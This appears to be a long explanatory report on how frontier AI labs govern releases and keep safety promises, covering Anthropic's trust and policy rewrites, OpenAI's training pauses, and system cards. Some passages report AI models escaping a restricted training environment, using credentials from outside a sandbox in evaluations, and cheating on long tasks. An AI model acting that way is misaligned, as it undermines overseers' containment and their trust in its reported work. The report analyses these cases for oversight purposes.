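Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested a different restraint, the promises its founders made when it was a non-profit. He sued in 2024, accusing the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of manipulating him into giving $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that if the case had reached its merits, the jurors and the judge would have considered whether the founders misappropriated his donations and broke promises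 to enrich themselves.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether the company broke its founding promises. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

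The testimony is still relevant to trust because a part-time committee depends on executives for much of what it knows, and their honesty affects whether it can do its job. Altman acknowledged under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses called him dishonest, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. These witnesses spoke in a bitter commercial dispute, and their opinions do not show that OpenAI misreported a safety test.

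### Anthropic's trust and its founders

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. The company had a different kind of safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. It recently appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. Thezvi thought the trust looked like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body.

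Accounts of the trust's power over releases differ. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, drawing on The Verge, that the trust can delay or stop a release. But in the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. The only power NDTV Profit found in the prospectus was to elect and remove directors, and it noted that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It seems safest to assume that the trust can only replace directors who refuse to stop a release, which would take longer than stopping it directly. The trust agreement is not public, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders cannot use it to settle the question.

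The trust's board majority also depends on a seat that was vacant in early October 2026. According to loops, the trust had filled three of its four seats, and the other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. With the fourth seat empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

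For the share sale, Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders must agree to dissolve the trust, so any one founder can block that. But thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust if employees supported them.

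Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against them and neutralise their control. Employees would have a strong financial reason to consider it, since NPR estimates that their combined shares are worth $232 billion. The same kind of financial interest helped to bring Altman back.

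Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither made a career in AI research, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret technical evidence. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating and governance committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

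Share-sale documents are useful because a company has to tell investors where its interests and theirs may diverge. Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It said it might delay or abandon opportunities. It also said the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported.

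But in the same document, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) emphasised, Anthropic gave no assurance that it would achieve its public purpose. The warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain about a costly delay, but they do not commit the company to one. Anthropic also told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety, but gave no figure for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It had said separately that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July.

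Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company whose executives can release a model over the objections of the lab's safety staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks without granting it. Alphabet can pay for a delay out of its advertising income more easily than its two rivals can, but the executives who would decide on a delay are also responsible for the company's profits.

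### Who decides at an open project

Most open research groups have no shareholders who could demand an early release, though Hugging Face has venture investors. At non-profits such as Ai2 and EleutherAI, the board has the legal authority to refuse an early release. The Swiss consortium consists of two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, so its leaders ultimately answer to the government that funds them.

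Funders have some influence over all of these groups. A foundation, a government or a company that donates computing time can refuse to support the next model or make safety tests a condition of its grant. But grants usually pay for results, and a funder that wants a national model or a well-known publication may be as impatient as an investor.

An open project has no pressure from shareholders, but that doesn't mean anyone there has the job of saying no. At an open project, as at a lab, an outsider should look for a named person or committee, separate from the team that built the model, with written authority to refuse a release. In a small group, the researchers who trained the model may also decide whether it is safe, and their credit depends on publishing it. In a volunteer project, one contributor with a copy of the weights could publish them without anyone's permission.

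This authority matters more at an open project because it ends on the day of release, whereas a closed lab's board can order a model off the company's servers months later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the International AI Safety Report, pointed out in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that no one can stop users from removing the safeguards after an open release. Hugging Face can remove an altered copy from its site, but people who already have it can keep it and upload it elsewhere.

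### Staff as a check

Employees often know about a dangerous model before any board or regulator does, and a lab cannot build its next model without them. In 2023, employees at one lab showed that they could reverse a board's decision within days, though they used that power to restore a chief executive and protect the company's future.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They addressed the government rather than their own managers, which makes sense if they believed no company would slow down alone.

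Others resigned, including Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but were locked in a race because they believed no one else would act responsibly, an example of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

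Coxon's account is good evidence about attitudes inside the companies, but he did not identify any model that either company had released carelessly. His resignation was unusual because important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, though he considered the risk from present models low.

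Amodei called for a slowdown in September in response to Coxon, and also backed independent evaluators inside the labs, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The same article cites a recent finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. Coxon's resignation drew a promise of more outside scrutiny but no obvious change of pace. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and does slow down when it needs to.

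### Whether careful people should leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio asked worried researchers to resign. He argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Executives say shareholders, rival companies and China leave them little choice, and each American company claims that only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejected these arguments and did not expect adequate regulation in time. He wanted researchers to move to groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. It has no shareholders, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

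Bengio was recruiting, so he had an interest in the answer. But he was also criticising a field he helped create, and he admitted that he had once played down the dangers to continue work he loved. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

Staying also helps because boards and committees learn about a model largely from the company's staff. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff may be less likely to report a problem or press for a delay. Resignations can move expertise from one lab to another without slowing either. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks.

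Staying is a weak check, however, if employees keep their concerns to themselves. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Employees who are willing to refuse work on a dangerous release, or to report it to the board or a regulator, can restrain a company more, though much depends on how well the law protects whistleblowers.

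Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to continue safety work on frontier models at METR. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. According to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), he called on the companies to report accidents and near misses, disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself, and let independent assessors confirm that they meet minimum standards. Benton can speak more freely at METR, but he has no more authority to stop a release than he had at Anthropic, because METR cannot order a lab to stop one.

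## Compare safety promises with later conduct

When nobody outside a lab can order it to stop, outsiders depend partly on the lab's promise to stop itself. A developer usually makes such a promise before it knows how much it will have to sacrifice to keep it. A reader can test the promise by finding its exact wording and date, working out what would count as keeping it, and checking what the developer did once keeping it required a large sacrifice.

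Whether a promise can be tested often depends on its wording. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an in-house method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty programme. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported success in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but outsiders at least know what it claims to have done and when. By contrast, the companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 committed themselves "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which any company with such a team could say it had done.

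### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines how 16 companies followed up on eight promises they had made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws and whether it limits which employees can access the model weights. They then searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met.

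The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, equivalent to four, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. The companies did worst on their promise to protect unreleased weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero on it, and the other eleven scored zero.

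A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a lab with excellent security may say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some of the promises were also a poor fit for some signatories. Wang and colleagues note that several companies largely do not develop models, so they have few model weights to guard.

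OpenAI's score of 83% shows that it documented most of what it had promised, but not that the promise changed its behaviour, since a company might have tested its models and set up a bounty programme anyway. Wang and colleagues blame part of this uncertainty on the White House, which set up no way to monitor what the companies did. They recommend precise wording, promises that fit each kind of company, and a public report from every signatory, for example after six months.

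OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) is a report of this kind, covering the promises the company made at the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. It presents OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as part of the company's progress. The document is a *safety framework*, which is a developer's published rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and for responding when they appear. Anyone can confirm that the framework exists, but it is harder to establish whether OpenAI follows it, and that became clearer only when a model approached one of the framework's limits.

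### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case of a demanding promise is in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials (Anthropic, 2023). Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help. Each level required stronger security and safeguards than the one below.

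Anthropic promised to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures we have implemented". Those measures were mainly security around the model's weights. It also promised to delay a release if the safeguards for users were not ready. The company called its main Level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government policy, it described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the document. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the promise covered both development and deployment.

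In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic also said it would measure a model's danger as if no other advanced AI systems existed. It would not accept a catastrophic risk from its own model just because a rival's model posed one, since that reasoning could start a race to the bottom.

Anthropic first had to keep this promise in May 2025, when it applied its Level 3 safeguards to some of its models. It had built filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and it says the policy led it to build them. Anthropic kept its promise, but by its own account the burden was reasonable, so this was a mild test.

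Anthropic had also relaxed some of the details by then. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before developing models at the level below. On 14 May it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the Level 3 security standard. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, not from the few employees able to steal the weights. That may well be right, but loosening a requirement just before it applies deserves extra scrutiny.

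The central promise remained after these edits. The 14 May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced it

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

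Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

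| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic promises to stop or delay** | Whenever a model's abilities outrun the required safeguards | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals are demonstrably careful |
| **If a careless rival is close behind** | It still stops | It makes no promise to stop |
| **How rivals' dangerous models affect the decision** | They do not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable | Anthropic may take them into account if its board and trust approve |
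| **Safeguards for more dangerous future models** | A list for each level, which Anthropic would write in advance | A strong argument for safety, with no fixed list |

The new policy does not promise a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader with a rival close behind has reason to cut precautions, so the promise is missing in the situation where a leader would be most tempted to cut them.

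Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times. In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, a change it described as mostly a clarification. In Version 3.4 (2026), in force from July, Anthropic promises that it "would strongly consider pausing". An outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the company could consider a pause and decide against one.

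Anthropic also changed its definition of a highly capable model. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. By July the definition was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automated research was a plausible cause. Anthropic excluded from the second condition cases where AI tools only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

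METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That pace seems close to that threshold but may not meet it, because Anthropic distinguishes faster research work from faster growth in what the models can do. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold and can also change it, so the company largely controls when its remaining promises to delay apply.

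### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, the highest levels might require precautions that no company could manage alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

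Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of AI development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others.

Ambiguous tests are a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, since Anthropic responded to the same ambiguity in 2025 by applying the stricter safeguards. The argument about security is stronger, because a company that promises security nobody can achieve might have to pause indefinitely. But Anthropic foresaw this in 2023, when it warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs and promised to pause if it fell behind. The argument about careless rivals may be correct, but Anthropic ruled out a closely related excuse in its 2023 policy. It also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

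Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it became very expensive to keep. It had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it published the change with its reasons, so this was not a breach. Anthropic says it rejected the option of keeping the wording but defining the higher levels so leniently that it would never have to stop. An open withdrawal is more honest than a promise the company privately expects to break. But outsiders who relied on the promise in 2023 now know that Anthropic will reconsider such commitments when circumstances change.

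A blogger draws a harsher conclusion in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The post quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thinks this reasoning is sound and is more worried because of it, since Anthropic could drop its promise without anyone having to lie. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, though the blogger does not claim the money caused the decision.

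The promise led Anthropic to treat its biological weapons filters as a condition of release in 2025, so some critics slightly overstate the case when they argue that a promise a company drops under competition never bound it at all. Keeping the promise required a moderate sacrifice at the time. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it if the sacrifice had been large, because the company removed it before that was tested.

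In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, in which it has to explain how dangerous its models are, what it does about the danger and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's models did not meet that condition in February. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, will see an almost complete version of the report and may publish their criticisms.

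The Long-Term Benefit Trust also gained a role in these decisions. Under version 3.0, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. These powers bear more directly on releases than its power to replace directors does. But they are less secure than its voting rights, because the policy is voluntary and the board can change it after consulting the trust.

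### Weaker pledges at other labs

Like Anthropic, other companies promised to stop and later retreated from that promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of companies' safety frameworks in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

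OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, but OpenAI must announce the change publicly and remain more careful than the rival. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has to show that a rival has already released such a system, while Anthropic's promise applies only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or careful.

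Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models with harmful aims of their own and models it uses only internally, but the institute asked it to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. Meta published more detail about how it identifies risks. The index's published summary contains verdicts on these two companies but doesn't compare their old and new wording, so it is weaker evidence than the successive versions of Anthropic's policy.

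Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped grade the companies, said that they now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. This overstates Anthropic's policy, which permits the company to release a model that carries serious risk if the company explains why the benefits are greater, but does not commit it to releasing one. Russell is right that the earlier policy would have forbidden some of the releases that the current one permits.

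### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI faced the kind of test that Anthropic's promise never did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "Critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

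OpenAI gave details eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work on Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety until then.

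OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its internal work. Automated detectors inspect a model's activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimated that the checks would add about 20% to the computing used for the work it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not charge customers for the monitoring.

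A second pause came in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the event to 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This makes later promises to pause more believable, because the company can carry them out more quickly.

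These pauses are better evidence than any statement of principle, because they delayed OpenAI's research while its competitors kept working. Anthropic told reporters in August that it did not need to slow down. The pauses also weaken the claim that no lab can stop alone without falling too far behind. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, argued in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not, so a lasting pause would have to cover the whole industry. A leading lab can lose two weeks without serious harm, and a pause of many months would test OpenAI's commitment much more severely.

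It is also unclear how much the promise influenced OpenAI's actions. OpenAI acted after one of its models was involved in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and the embarrassment alone might have forced changes. The company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the intrusion but acknowledged that it had added urgency. The Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework gave the company a second reason to stop, and it followed the framework rather than rewriting it first. Outsiders know the length and extent of both pauses largely from OpenAI.

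OpenAI then proposed making such decisions more routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a developer should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star", so the proposal is not evidence that the company already meets it.

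### Holding back a model or a training run

A lab can also finish a model and restrict its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This may be the model that did badly in safety evaluations in late September. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release.

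A lab that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can still learn from using the model internally, and it can announce the model to show customers and investors that it has something powerful. An outside reader therefore needs to know whether the lab kept using the model for its own research during the delay, because restricting only public access leaves the risks inside the company in place.

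Anthropic slowed its model development in November, days after its shares began trading. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January, a six-week delay, and shifted technical staff to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The article also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but says Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, so the extent of the pause is uncertain.

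The postponed training run is a partial answer to critics of the February rewrite. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, and Amodei described it as precautionary rather than a response to a particular danger. The delay came when new shareholders had the most reason to want growth. But nobody outside Anthropic can check when the run would otherwise have started, and a six-week delay is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model.

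Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He opposes a general pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a sympathetic but critical reader, replied that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not. This seems a fair reading of the record, so outsiders have to look at each decision rather than rely on the company's general reputation.

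### How the outside scorecards compare developers

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index compares the conduct of nine companies, including several that publish their models' weights, on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey, up to 3 June. Seven reviewers then graded each company from A, worth 4 points, to F, worth 0, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral.

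Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which mostly sell closed models, took the first three places in the ranking. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, the five companies best known for open weights, all scored lower. But openness doesn't explain the whole ranking. Elon Musk's xAI also mainly sells access to closed models, and it came seventh, behind Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai. The reviewers found that xAI's rules didn't link dangerous test results to release decisions.

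The scores depend heavily on judgement. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. The institute campaigns on AI risk and some of the reviewers publicly advocate regulation, so the reviewers may be stricter than other experts, though that alone would not explain why some companies scored higher than others. The index also rewards written policies and survey answers, which large companies with compliance staff can produce more easily. It ends before OpenAI's pauses, so it omits the best recent evidence in that company's favour.

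SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the risk management that companies describe in their safety frameworks and related documents. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. The order is similar to the index's, except that Meta came ahead of Google DeepMind. The low scores suggest that even a company that followed its framework exactly would leave large gaps in managing risk. These ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's pauses.

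### What open developers promised

Companies that publish weights have made fewer promises, but some have made them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) agreed with other companies to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a full one. A missing framework is good evidence of a broken promise, unlike a missing security document, because the companies had promised to publish the framework.

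Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework either. The institute attributed their ratings, and Z.ai's, mainly to rules imposed by the Chinese government rather than to the companies' own choices. Simply counting broken promises would make these companies look better, because a developer that makes no promises has none to break, and would penalise Anthropic for promising so much. Outsiders still have better grounds for judging Anthropic, because its old policy records what it once thought a careful developer should do.

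There is much less evidence about non-profits. All the signatories of the White House commitments were companies, and neither Wang and colleagues nor the institute graded EleutherAI, Ai2 or the Swiss consortium. Their absence from the scorecards doesn't show how careful they are.

Open projects mostly promise openness, and anyone can check whether they deliver it. If a project promises weights, data and code, users will notice on the day of release if one is missing. But a project could keep that promise and still publish a dangerous model. Because it cannot recall the weights, its most valuable safety promise would be to list in writing the abilities that would lead it to withhold them, and to test for those abilities before release.

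Such a promise would be easier to check in one respect than a lab's promise to pause training. A lab can continue a training run in private, but when an open project publishes a model, other researchers can test whether it exceeds the project's own limit.

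## Judge what a closed lab's safety tests show

Most public evidence about a closed model's dangers comes from the company that sells it. The main source is the *system card*, a document the developer publishes at release to report the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A reader should ask who ran each test, on which version of the model and for how long, and what result would have stopped the release.

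### A system card from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has stricter filters for biology and computer security. Mythos goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

One of Anthropic's own tests measured how often Mythos would break out of a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, a large improvement on 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, scored 3.3%, but if both models faced the same scenarios,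 the difference is only about four scenarios and could easily be chance. These figures don't show how often the models would escape in ordinary use, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping.

For biology and related fields, Anthropic gave experts research problems to work on with the model's help, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the card. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

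Anthropic decided the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what higher score would have reached it. Unless a developer says in advance which score would change its decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed a test or the developer simply judged the result acceptable.

Three outside groups also tested the underlying model before release: METR, an evaluator called Frontier Design, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the released model's research ability. They are less informative about anything else that changed between the two versions.

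The card also leaves out some information readers need to judge the company as a whole. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate was for a newer model that only Anthropic's staff could use. Thezvi thought Mythos 5.2 was so close to that model in ability that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below its own threshold for automated research.

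A system card is easier to interpret beside earlier ones. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based part of its risk assessment on a comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and no more worrying. This approach is reasonable, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. By November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, which appears to be higher than "very low".

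System cards also change after publication. Two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic corrected their *System Card* (2026) because several figures had Mythos's name where Fable's belonged. The two have different safeguards, so a wrong label can change what a result means.

### How an honest developer's tests can mislead

A developer can give outsiders too favourable a picture without lying, partly because it chooses what to measure. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research. Anthropic had surveyed how its staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question wording, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

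Commercial pressure can affect these choices even when no one intends to deceive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a company under pressure to launch may push its safety team to test less or approve a model early. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. The experts in Anthropic's biology trial had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. Someone with better tools might have got more out of it, so the low feasibility scores may understate its ability. Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes long tasks that AI models appeared to have completed but had actually cheated on.

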